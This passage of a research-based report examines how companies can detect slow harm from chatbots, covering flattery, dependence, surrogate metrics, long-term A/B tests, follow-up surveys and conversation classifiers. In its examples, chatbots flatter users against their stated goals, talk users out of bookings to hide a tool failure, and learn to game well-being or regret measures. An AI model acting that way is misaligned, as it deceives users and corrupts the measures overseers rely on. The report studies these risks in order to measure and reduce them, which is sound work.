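A satisfied user can be worse off because they lack a fact that would have changed their rating, like the shoppers in the earlier experiment who did not yet know they had bought the wrong product. This standard of harm accepts the user's own goals, so it is the hardest to call paternalistic. It justifies telling people the fact, fixing the chatbot and discounting the rating, but not overruling someone who hears the fact and doesn't mind. Many of GPT-4o's admirers knew about its reputation for flattery and wanted the model anyway. Some facts are also true only of groups. The fall in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found was an average,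 so a company could warn users of the risk but could not tell any particular user that their own friendships had suffered.

When users later regret a chatbot's help, the judgment is their own, as when people told Claude they wished they had never sent the messages it drafted. Their regret can justify features that help people avoid a repeat, such as a suggestion to wait before sending an angry message. Regret is decent evidence of harm, though people also regret sensible decisions that turned out badly. A lack of regret is poor evidence of safety, because people who still believe a chatbot's conspiracy theory don't regret believing it.

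People may also act on impulse in ways they would reject on reflection. Someone who opens a chatbot at 11 p.m. to ask one question and is still using it at 2 a.m. has used it a lot without wanting to. Such cases justify offering tools like time limits that users set for themselves, but they don't justify assuming that the considered answer is always wiser, because people often answer surveys with what they think they ought to want.

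People may not anticipate what will draw them to a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. Those who imagined talking to a friend or relative put much more weight on emotional support than those who imagined talking to a chatbot (d = 0.77), but the two groups didn't differ significantly on practical advice. Yet among other participants, those who later chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to choose it because they felt it understood them. These participants answered different questions, so the results don't show that anyone contradicted themselves.

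The last standard is an external measure of health or functioning, such as sleep, school results or symptoms of depression. It can reveal harm to someone who is satisfied, has no regrets and would say the same after careful thought, such as a person happily absorbed in a delusion. Evidence of such harm can justify checking on people and, in an emergency, intervening. This standard is also the most open to abuse, because someone has to decide what healthy functioning is, and psychiatrists once wrongly classified gay people as ill. People may also reasonably accept a worse score for something they value, as new parents do with sleep. A decline is a good reason to ask what is happening, but it usually doesn't justify overruling the person.

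### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A company can mistake impulse for enjoyment even if it wants its users to be happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Their mathematical model describes feeds of posts or videos, but it could equally describe a chatbot, with each exchange treated as one item in the feed.

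In the model, two selves share control of the user. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, and if it does, the user continues automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user cannot leave until the impulsive self loses interest. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

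The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and impulse adds another p/(1 − p). This gives

items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Impulse therefore lengthens the session and lowers the benefit. Suppose that each useful exchange is worth 2 and the user's time is worth 1:

| Version of the chatbot | p | q | Exchanges | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
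| Original | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Harder to put down | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| Harder still | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4 | 0 |
| More useful | 0 | 3/4 | 4 | 4 |

When the company makes the chatbot harder to put down, perhaps by ending replies with teasers, use doubles to four exchanges and the net benefit falls to zero. If p rises further, the reflective self expects to lose by opening the app, so use drops to none. The company's engagement figures would look best just before the user quit. The last version also gets four exchanges, because it gives the user more worth asking about, and its net benefit is 4. A company that counted only exchanges could not tell it apart from the version with no net benefit.

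Kleinberg and colleagues allow that something hard to put down can still be good for the user. A livelier explanation may appeal to both the impulsive and the reflective self, and its added value can more than make up for its being moderately harder to put down. Use and benefit can also diverge without impulse, since a tutor that spreads a simple answer over ten exchanges gains engagement while giving less value. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement does little damage when nothing on offer is very hard to put down and everything is about equally valuable.

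The model rests on the assumptions that the reflective self is the true judge of the user's welfare and that people can predict whether a session will be worth their time. But someone who always expects to stay for five minutes, and always stays longer, might keep using the chatbot even though it leaves them worse off.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site when it ranked posts by predicted engagement than when it showed the newest first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people also said they preferred the posts that the ranking selected.

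In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets from the engagement ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about each tweet whether the user wanted to see more like it.

Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the newest-first tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political tweets selected by the ranking were considerably angrier and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. So the ranking roughly matched what people wanted on average, but not on politics, where a mismatch probably mattered most.

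Milli and colleagues then worked out what each person would have seen if Twitter had ranked the same tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. The resulting tweets were less angry and less partisan, mainly because fewer came from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, but attacks on the other side did not. When they broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile ones, hostile content fell sharply without the same loss of tweets from the other side.

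The experiment had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a real service might find civil opponents whom people would gladly read. A quick "yes", "no" or "indifferent" is also hardly a considered judgement. Still, the result suggests a limit to asking chatbot users what they want, since they might ask for fewer teasers but just as much flattery.

### When the chatbot changes what people want

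Harm is harder to identify when the chatbot has changed what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman named Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant has learned from training that soothing people's worries about their health pleases them more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly, but she is content and approves of everything the assistant did, even though the outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

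Neither regret nor reflection can settle whether Alice is worse off. She has no regrets, and her answer on reflection would depend on when she was asked. A medical test could show that her health had declined, but she might reply that she no longer minds.

Carroll and colleagues examined eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
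| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any manipulation is acceptable if it succeeds |
| The person at the start | The system holds people to wishes they might have outgrown |
| The person they would have become without the system | The system cannot help them do better than that |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their wishes to develop as they would have anyway | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
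| The person right now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays, and the system cannot plan |
| One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose |
| Every version, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Doing nothing may be the only option |

A rule that favours one version of a person, even the original one, can sacrifice the interests of the others. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy. Requiring every version to agree avoids this, but there may be nothing useful that they all accept. Forbidding influence altogether would rule out tutors and therapists, whose job is to change people.

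More data about what people want would not solve this, since the examples already assume that the system knows it perfectly. Nor are the numbers alone enough to tell whether a change is good. In the earlier example, Bob hates his first conspiracy theory and then comes to love them. The numbers would be the same if a coach had led him to love running, but the coach would have done him a favour. Because these cases are invented, they prove that each rule can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help their friends acceptably without having solved the problem.

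GPT-4o's defenders became attached to the model by using it, but that alone is not a reason to dismiss their protests, since friends, teachers and books also change what people want. How the change happened matters more, including whether the chatbot deceived its users and whether they would have agreed to the change beforehand. In Kirk's trial, people who talked to warm chatbots became more interested in AI companionship, with no measurable effect on their health. Whether this change harmed them depends largely on whether they would have objected to it at the start.

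### Choosing what to monitor

A company can start monitoring before it decides whose judgement counts. It can track user approval alongside measures based on several of these standards, and investigate when they diverge. It should report the measures separately. If approval rises while users sleep less, a combined score hides that trade-off behind weights the company chose.

The company should also ask people early on what they want from the chatbot and what they want to avoid, because after six months the chatbot may have changed what they want. The early answers should not bind anyone, since people are entitled to change their minds, but without them nobody can tell whether people have changed.

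Developers have to keep some of these measures out of training, because a chatbot rewarded for lowering users' reported loneliness could learn to persuade them to report less loneliness.

Giving users more choice partly answers the paternalism objection. OpenAI, for example, now lets people pick a tone such as "Friendly". But Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that such options are enough to prevent harm, because many people will pick the flattering one.

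The more a company's response to possible harm restricts users, the stronger the evidence for it should be. A company needs little evidence to correct a false claim or offer a time limit, and somewhat more to make a chatbot less flattering by default. Removing a model that people rely on can itself do harm, so the company should have strong evidence or a good practical reason, and should give people enough time to adjust. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it gave users about two weeks' notice.

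## Can experiments and follow-up questions reveal slow harm?

A company that suspects its chatbot is gradually harming users can run its A/B tests for months instead of days. It can also ask users what happened after a conversation, in addition to whether they liked it. Search engines, video sites and social networks have used both methods for years, and much of the evidence on how well the methods work comes from those services.

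### Keeping some users on an old version

A holdback group is a random sample of users who stay on an older version while everyone else gets each update. After six months, the difference between the groups shows the combined effect of all the company's changes. In the earlier invented example, a model's sycophancy score rose gradually by 10 points between January and April. Comparing the other users with a holdback group still on the January model would show the full rise and any effect that three months of flattery had on those users.

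Social networks have long kept such groups. Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes a group of users whom Facebook leaves out of its experiments so that it can measure the experiments' cumulative effect. Collis used this group as a ready-made nine-year experiment on advertising. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) mentions a group that Twitter began keeping on a chronological feed in 2016. A 2022 paper found that these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than everyone else.

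A holdback group can show that something in the past ten updates did harm, but not which update it was. The company would have to test the likely ones separately. Maintaining the group also requires the company to keep an old model running and deny some people improvements, such as more accurate medical answers. The old model must stay frozen, because if engineers retrain it on ratings from all users, it may pick up the behaviors it was supposed to lack.

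The new version can also affect people in the holdback group, for example if they use it through a work account or get advice from a friend who has it. This usually makes the new version's effect look smaller than it is. A test that compares users will miss harm to other people, such as a partner who receives an angry message the chatbot drafted.

Dropout is a worse problem, because it can make a harmful version look good. If the new version makes some people miserable and they delete their accounts, a survey of the remaining users may show higher average well-being. The company therefore has to compare everyone it originally assigned to each group and try to reach those who left.

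### Google's study of advertising

When a long A/B test finds a difference, it may be unclear whether the new version is affecting users now or has changed them over the preceding months. Google faced this problem with ads on its search pages. People who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, a habit known as ads blindness, and this reduces the value of every later ad. A short test might well show only that more ads bring in more money.

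*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google isolated the learned habit. Running the test for longer did not work, because the immediate effect of the ads varied with the season and with other changes to the search engine, often by more than the effect of the habit.

Their first solution was to end the experiment with a period in which both groups saw the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what the groups had seen before.

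But researchers learned nothing until the test ended, often months later. So they added a second group, drawn afresh each day from users who normally saw the old ads, and showed it the new ads for that day only. On any given day, both groups saw the same ads and differed only in what they had seen before, so Google could compare them to track the habit as it formed.

The studies usually lasted about three months. Users' clicking habits changed quickly at first, then more slowly as they approached a new level. In response, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

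The same design would suit a chatbot. Suppose one group uses a flattering version for three months, and each day a new sample of other users gets it for one day. Both groups are talking to the same model, so if the long-term users ask it to make personal decisions for them more often than the one-day users do, the users have changed. Ratings alone could not establish this. Moving everyone to the old version afterwards would show whether the habit lasts.

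The experiment would be harder in some ways with chatbots than with ads. A chatbot with a memory brings old conversations into new ones, so the two groups would not get quite the same replies even from the same model. People might also react to the sudden change in personality instead of the personality itself. And the method measures an average, so it cannot identify the individuals who have become dependent.

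A simpler alternative is to release a new version to users in randomly assigned waves, then compare people who have had it for twelve weeks with people who have had it for four weeks or not at all. This comparison takes few resources, but there is no control group left once the last wave gets the update.

### How often do early results reverse?

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought effects were rarely positive in the short run and negative in the long run, or the reverse. At Netflix, for instance, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months in 95% of the 200 A/B tests reviewed. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), which also draws on 200 Netflix tests, concludes that testing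 more ideas quickly is probably worth the loss of accuracy.

However, the exceptions cluster in changes to the quality of what users see, which is where flattery would belong:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some safeguards against clickbait and other poor content | Activity up on most measures after a month | Activity down after two years |
| YouTube showed fewer "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
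| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent down | Time spent up after a year |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | Users put more effort into refining searches | Users came back less often |

The Bing result is the closest parallel to a chatbot that gives poor answers. People had to work harder to finish the same task, and a careless analyst could have mistaken the extra effort for enthusiasm.

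Each of these later results is a change in how much people used the product. The companies discovered these long-term effects because bad content eventually drove users away or good content brought them back. A flattering chatbot might never drive its users away. If they keep enjoying it while their friendships weaken, a test that measures only activity will show good results even after two years, so a long test also needs to measure an outcome other than use.

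Even when an effect never reverses, it can take a long time to grow. Participants in the workshop said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily use can take about a month to reach half its eventual size. If a chatbot's effect on its users grew along a similar curve, its size on day t would be

final effect × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

That means 15% of the final effect would appear after seven days, the length of Meta's tests, and 88% after ninety. The number of users a test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so measuring this effect on day seven would take about 45 times as many users as measuring it at full size.

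### Predicting the later result

Companies rarely want to wait for months, so they look for a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that predicts the later one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several. The method has four steps:

1. Find past users for whom the company has both early measurements S and the later outcome Y, as well as background information X, such as age.
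2. Use their data to estimate μ(s, x), the average later outcome for people with early measurements s and background x. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Run a short A/B test and calculate the index for everyone in it.
4. Subtract the old version's average index from the new version's. The result is the estimated long-term effect.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California whose participants had been followed for nine years. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three others. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments were enough to come close to the true long-term effect. For employment, the estimate was also more precise than one based on the nine-year results, with a standard error 35% smaller.

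Predicting long-term effects from early measurements requires assigning people to chatbot versions at random, or as good as randomly once their background is taken into account. The link between early and later outcomes must also be the same for past users as for people in the test. The most demanding assumption, called surrogacy, is that once you know someone's early measurements and background, knowing which version they used doesn't help you predict how they will fare.

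Flattery would break that assumption. For example, the makers of a tutoring chatbot might care about end-of-year exam marks. In the first month, they record the percentage of replies that get a thumbs up and each student's mark on a quiz taken without the chatbot. Among past students, each extra percentage point of approval predicted 0.2 extra exam marks, and each extra quiz mark predicted 0.5.

Now a new version raises approval by 10 points by telling students how clever they are, while quiz marks fall by 2. The index predicts a gain of

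0.2 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 mark

But approval predicted exam marks in the past because students liked explanations that taught them something. Approval earned by praise may not raise exam marks, in which case the true effect is a loss of 1 mark. Two students with the same approval and quiz marks would then have different expected exam marks, depending on which version they had used.

Athey and colleagues give a similar example, in which clicks may predict purchases when an ad is informative but do not when it is clickbait. They recommend combining several early measurements, such as clicks and time spent on the seller's website, to reduce the error. In the tutoring example, including the quiz reduces the error, but the combined index still shows the effect in the wrong direction.

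Nobody can detect this failure from the data the method uses, because the past users never had the new version and the people in the short test have no exam marks yet. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company must run at least some long experiments to find out whether its surrogates work. Even those may be falsely reassuring, because teams usually stop obviously bad tests early, which leaves more long-term evidence about successful changes than about harmful ones. A surrogate that worked when a company made replies faster may also fail when it changes the chatbot's personality.

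Past data can also mislead when a hidden cause affects both early and later use. For example, people with plenty of free time may use a product heavily both now and next year, although early use does not cause later use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that ignoring hidden causes can lead a company to overestimate long-term effects. The company may then choose changes that raise engagement now but lower retention later. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for cases with hidden causes, but a new chatbot personality that changes what users' approval means would still be a problem.

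The safest surrogate is often an early measurement of the outcome itself. Workshop participants found this hard to improve on, and it also worked for job training, where early employment predicted later employment. A company that wants to predict users' loneliness at six months should probably start by measuring their loneliness at one month rather than by using thumbs-up ratings.

### Why small tests miss rare harm

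Suppose that a serious harm, such as a delusion that the chatbot reinforces, affects 0.10% of users on the old version and 0.15% on the new one. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting this increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of users it needs in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. This gives about 78,000 users in each group.

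That figure assumes the company can identify every affected user without error. In practice it would probably use an imperfect classifier. If the classifier also flags 1% of unaffected users, the measured rates are 1.10% and 1.15%. About ten in eleven flags on the old version are then false alarms, and the real increase is much harder to distinguish from chance.

| Conditions | Users needed in each group |
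|---|---|
| Every affected user identified, no false alarms | 78,000 |
| The same, but a fifth of the old version's group also gets the new version's effects | 127,000 |
| Classifier flags 1% of unaffected users | 710,000 |
| Classifier flags 1% of unaffected users and misses half of affected ones | 2.7 million |

In a test with 10,000 people in each group, the expected number of cases would be 10 on the old version and 15 on the new one. Even if every case were identified, the test would have at best about a one-in-six chance of finding a significant difference. In a trial of 1,000 people, a harm that affects one user in a thousand has a 37% chance of not occurring at all. Academic trials of roughly that size, including several described earlier, can measure modest effects on the average person but provide almost no information about rare disasters.

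Large chatbot companies have enough users for these tests, but a one-week test will miss harm that takes two months to appear, however many users it includes. The tests also raise an ethical problem, because the company learns about the harm by letting it happen. In the simplest case above, about 39 extra people in the new version's group would be harmed. With the 1% false-alarm rate, the larger test would harm about 355, so a better classifier would reduce the number of people harmed as well as the cost of the test.

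Skipping the test may be worse, because releasing the same version to 100 million people would harm 50,000 extra users. That is a good reason to test a version that seems safe, but not to continue the test once there is strong evidence of harm. A company should decide in advance what result would end the test, and should let someone outside the product team make the call. Checking the results every week makes false alarms more likely unless the company adjusts for the repeated checks, though stopping a safe version by mistake usually does less harm than continuing a dangerous one.

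If a company believes a version is harmful, it should not keep people on it just to get a cleaner comparison. When it can't replace the version for everyone at once, it can choose at random whom to switch first. The people still waiting then serve as the comparison group, and no one waits longer than necessary.

### Asking again after the advice

When users rate a conversation as it ends, most of its consequences have not happened yet. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a browser extension that asks users to reconsider their ratings later. It detects conversations about practical matters such as travel, shopping, job applications and relationships, then asks the user to rate them on qualities such as usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness. If a related event follows, such as an email confirming a hotel booking, the extension asks whether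 the chatbot influenced the decision and whether the user would change the rating.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations and collected follow-up answers on 71. Ratings of trust changed significantly (p = 0.045), mostly downward, and participants said this was because they had checked other sources or looked at their options again. The study shows that the method can work, but its evidence for a change in trust is weak. If the researchers tested all six qualities they asked about, there was roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one would show a change this significant by luck.

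BITE's trigger can also miss harmful advice. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a booking assistant learned to talk people out of trips when its booking tool failed. Someone who stays at home gets no confirmation email, so BITE would not send them a question about the advice. A company can avoid this by also sending questions to a random sample of users after a fixed time, such as two weeks.

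The wording of a follow-up question should match the harm being studied. "Did you send the message?" and "What happened next?" ask about consequences, while "Do you regret it?" asks users to judge them. It matters whether people acted on the advice, because a more persuasive chatbot can do more damage with the same bad suggestion. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

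Sharma and colleagues looked for regret in conversations with Claude, but counted it only if users connected it to something Claude had done. "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" qualified, but a general remark about making bad choices did not. That rule excludes regrets unrelated to the chatbot, but it also misses users who never make the connection. Users don't need to make it in a randomised test of two chatbot versions, because ordinary bad luck should be equally common in both groups. A higher rate of regret in one group therefore suggests that its version caused the difference.

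If 12% of the old version's users regret acting on a piece of advice and 15% of the new version's users do, the company needs about 2,000 answers from each group to detect the difference. At a 5% response rate, it would have to invite about 41,000 people per group. It must also check that the two groups are equally likely to answer, since people embarrassed by a bad decision may not want to discuss it.

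Linking a private conversation to what someone did later is intrusive. BITE keeps users' browsing history on their own computers and, with their permission, shares only the history from between the conversation and the follow-up. People who refuse may differ from those who agree, so asking permission can make the sample less representative.

### Measuring well-being, and whose

Psychologists have questionnaires for loneliness, depression and life satisfaction that they have tested on large groups to check that they measure what they claim to. Mitchell and colleagues list newer ones for chatbot users, which cover compulsive use, unhealthy emotional attachment and dependence. They warn against having a model guess people's scores from their messages, because such guesses are at best weak approximations that hold only in a particular context.

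Well-being scales can detect harm that a user has not connected with the chatbot, but they respond slowly to changes in a product. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to what social networks show people usually shift these measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Detecting a shift of 0.05 takes about 6,300 answers from each group. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its feed and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that went without it for six months.

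Narrower questions can detect effects that questions about general well-being miss. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative comparison with other people fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change. A chatbot company might ask users whether they had stayed up later than they meant to or cancelled plans with a friend. Such questions could reveal a problem within weeks, but only if the company had thought to ask about it.

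Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a new version lowers well-being by half a standard deviation among 2% of users and doesn't affect anyone else. The overall average falls by 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 157,000 answers from each group. If the company surveyed only the vulnerable 2%, it would need about 63 from each group.

The company has to identify vulnerable users before the test begins, using age, an initial questionnaire or past behaviour. If it waits, the new version may affect who appears vulnerable. A warmer chatbot might encourage more people to mention that they are lonely, so the "lonely users" in the two groups would no longer be comparable. A new version can also change what people talk about, so results by topic have the same problem unless the company uses the topics people discussed before the test.

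Checking many groups creates false alarms, which is one reason Li and colleagues warn that poorly designed subgroup analysis is unreliable. With twenty independent groups and no real harm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference. Correcting for this would raise the number of answers needed from 63 to about 120, but detecting the harm this way would still be far easier than finding it in the overall average. Privacy is a harder problem because the company would need to keep a record of which users are depressed or isolated.

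### Training on hindsight

Developers can also train a chatbot on later ratings. In the shopping experiment described earlier, Liang and colleagues reduced buyers' regret by training a chatbot on ratings that simulated customers gave after seeing what they had bought. Collecting such ratings from real customers would be slow, and letting people suffer bad outcomes to get them would be unethical. Instead, a language model predicted what would happen after each conversation, and a simulated customer saw that prediction before rating the chatbot.

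The predictions don't have to be perfect, as long as the model that makes them doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims, because the chatbot then gains nothing from a false claim.

Hindsight training also worked for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses, and its benefits carried over to some tasks the model wasn't trained on. On a set of tests for made-up information, where higher is better, the original model scored 0.44, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.43 and the one trained on hindsight 0.50. The improvement was much smaller on a sycophancy test, where lower is better and the scores were 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667, in the same order.

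A model can easily predict whether a television will have the feature a customer asked for, but predicting whether six months of reassurance will leave someone isolated would be much harder. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated, long-running situations will need a more adaptable method. In their study with real people, participants who bought nothing received no new information before giving their second rating, so the study, like BITE, could reveal little about harm from being talked out of something good.

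Any follow-up measure can also become a target for optimization. A chatbot rewarded when users report little regret might learn to reassure them about bad decisions instead of helping them avoid those. A user whose wishes have changed, like Alice, who stopped minding her poor diet, would give the chatbot a good rating no matter how long the company waited to ask.

A company's own staff can also make a measure less reliable. One participant in Sigerson's workshop said that use after seven days might predict use after sixty, until a team starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Seven-day use then rises but no longer predicts long-term use as well. Meta took a similar risk when, as Han and colleagues reported, it trained its assistant to earn hearts, partly because people who gave them tended to stay.

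### What YouTube learned from surveys

YouTube at first recommended videos that people were likely to click on, which rewarded misleading titles. In 2012 it switched to measuring how long people watched. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to YouTube, so a short test judged on views would have rejected the change. Cunningham and colleagues report that retention rose in the long run.

Watch time was also flawed, because people sometimes stay up late watching videos they later wish they had skipped. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counted only the time spent on videos rated four or five. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, YouTube director Todd Beaupré gives another example of misleading watch time, a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes.

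A survey of randomly chosen viewers avoids some of the self-selection in thumbs-up ratings, but its results depend on the wording. Several companies told Cunningham and colleagues that nearly everyone answers 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once offered four positive answers ("good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding") and one negative answer ("not good"), which at least separates mild approval from delight.

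Few people answer surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and it checks the predictions against real answers held out of the training data. Such predictions can be poor. One company reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, which means the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Optimising for predicted satisfaction also risks overoptimisation, just as optimising for a model of thumbs-up ratings does.

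YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Arab News reported concerns that promoting the most satisfying videos could trap people in bubbles of misinformation. For news and scientific subjects, YouTube also has trained evaluators judge whether videos are accurate and trustworthy, and uses their judgements to demote videos that viewers may have enjoyed. After YouTube began demoting misleading and borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they didn't subscribe to.

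## What can a company detect by reading conversations?

YouTube's evaluators judge a video by its content, regardless of what viewers thought of it. A chatbot company can judge conversations the same way, for example by counting how often the chatbot endorsed a delusion or encouraged someone to rely on it instead of friends. It can then estimate each problem's prevalence, which is the share of conversations, messages or users that show it. Unlike an approval rate, a prevalence estimate doesn't depend on users noticing the problem or choosing to leave a rating.

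### From a sample to an estimate

The company draws a random sample from all its traffic, including conversations that users didn't rate. People can't read enough conversations to measure a rare problem. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the small OpenAI team that reads disturbing chats cannot keep up. So a language model classifies each conversation in the sample using a written definition of the problem, and experts label some of the same conversations to measure how often the model is wrong.

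The labels give two numbers. Recall, s, is the share of real cases that the classifier flags. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. If the classifier flags a share q of the whole sample, the corrected estimate is

prevalence = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose a classifier has 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and it flags 1.4% of conversations. The corrected prevalence is about 0.5%, and roughly 70% of the flags are false alarms.

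The correction is very sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate, f. If the 1% came from 10 false alarms among 1,000 harmless conversations, the true value of f could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%, and the prevalence could then be between zero and 1.1%. Changes over time are easier to measure, because a constant false-alarm rate cancels out when the company subtracts one month's estimate from another's. But a new model with a different writing style may change the false-alarm rate, so experts need to label new examples for each version.

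To detect a change in the model, the company should calculate the rate separately for each version and user group. It can then hold the mix of users constant by weighting each group's rate by that group's share of traffic in a starting month. It should also keep the unweighted rate, since a chatbot that behaves no worse can still do more harm if more of its users are vulnerable.

Transcripts rarely show harm itself, so *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks only for risky behaviour in the chatbot's replies. The Microsoft researchers chose eight kinds, such as claiming to have emotions, asking users to stay for the chatbot's sake and promising always to agree with them. A classifier that needs little computing power reads every reply and passes the suspicious ones to a language model to check. On replies that a person had labelled, 86%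 of the system's flags were correct and it found 76% of the risky behaviour, averaged across the eight kinds. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the classifier reduced the language model's work by 97%.

Flags that are accurate in one setting may be less accurate in another. When the researchers checked flagged replies from people with delusions, about 97% of the flags were correct. On Replika, a companion app, about 76% were correct, though the sample was small. Role-play is especially hard to judge there, because a chatbot that writes "*takes your hand*" may be telling a story or claiming to have a body.

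### OpenAI's estimates of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's estimates of how often users showed possible signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

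The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so Platformer estimated that 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania and that each of the other groups had 1.2 million people. Many people have psychosis or suicidal thoughts for reasons unrelated to a chatbot, and some will mention this in a conversation, so these figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed.

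False alarms could also account for a good part of the estimates. If 7 in 10,000 users really showed signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier that found them all but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would flag about 17 of every 10,000 users, 10 of them by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that small differences in method can change the figures considerably, but its announcement does not give the classifiers' error rates. Expert labels can't resolve every case, because clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were desirable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

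Errors can affect the count of users more than the count of messages. Suppose people send 30 messages a week on average and a tenth of the messages flagged for psychosis or mania are false alarms. Real signs would tend to come from the same few people, but most false alarms would each come from a different person. Unless OpenAI requires more than one sign before it counts someone, the false alarms would add about 0.03% of users to the count, which is over 40% of the published 0.07%.

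OpenAI has not revised these estimates in its later general updates, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), but newer figures are available for ChatGPT's own replies. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used classifiers to measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking models broke the company's rules in live conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, replies that broke the rules on emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, while replies that broke the rules on self-harm fell from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000.

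The rise in emotional reliance is too large to be sampling error, because the GPT-5.4 figure represents more than 200 replies in a sample of about 700,000. It could still come from a change in what users were saying or in the system prompt. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attachments and people who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

### Looking for problems nobody has defined

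A classifier counts only the problems it was designed to detect. To find others, a company can have a model describe each conversation, group similar descriptions, and write a summary of each group for researchers to read. Sharma and colleagues used Anthropic's tool for this, Clio, in their study of disempowerment to examine patterns without reading people's conversations. One summary described users who called Claude "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for basic decisions.

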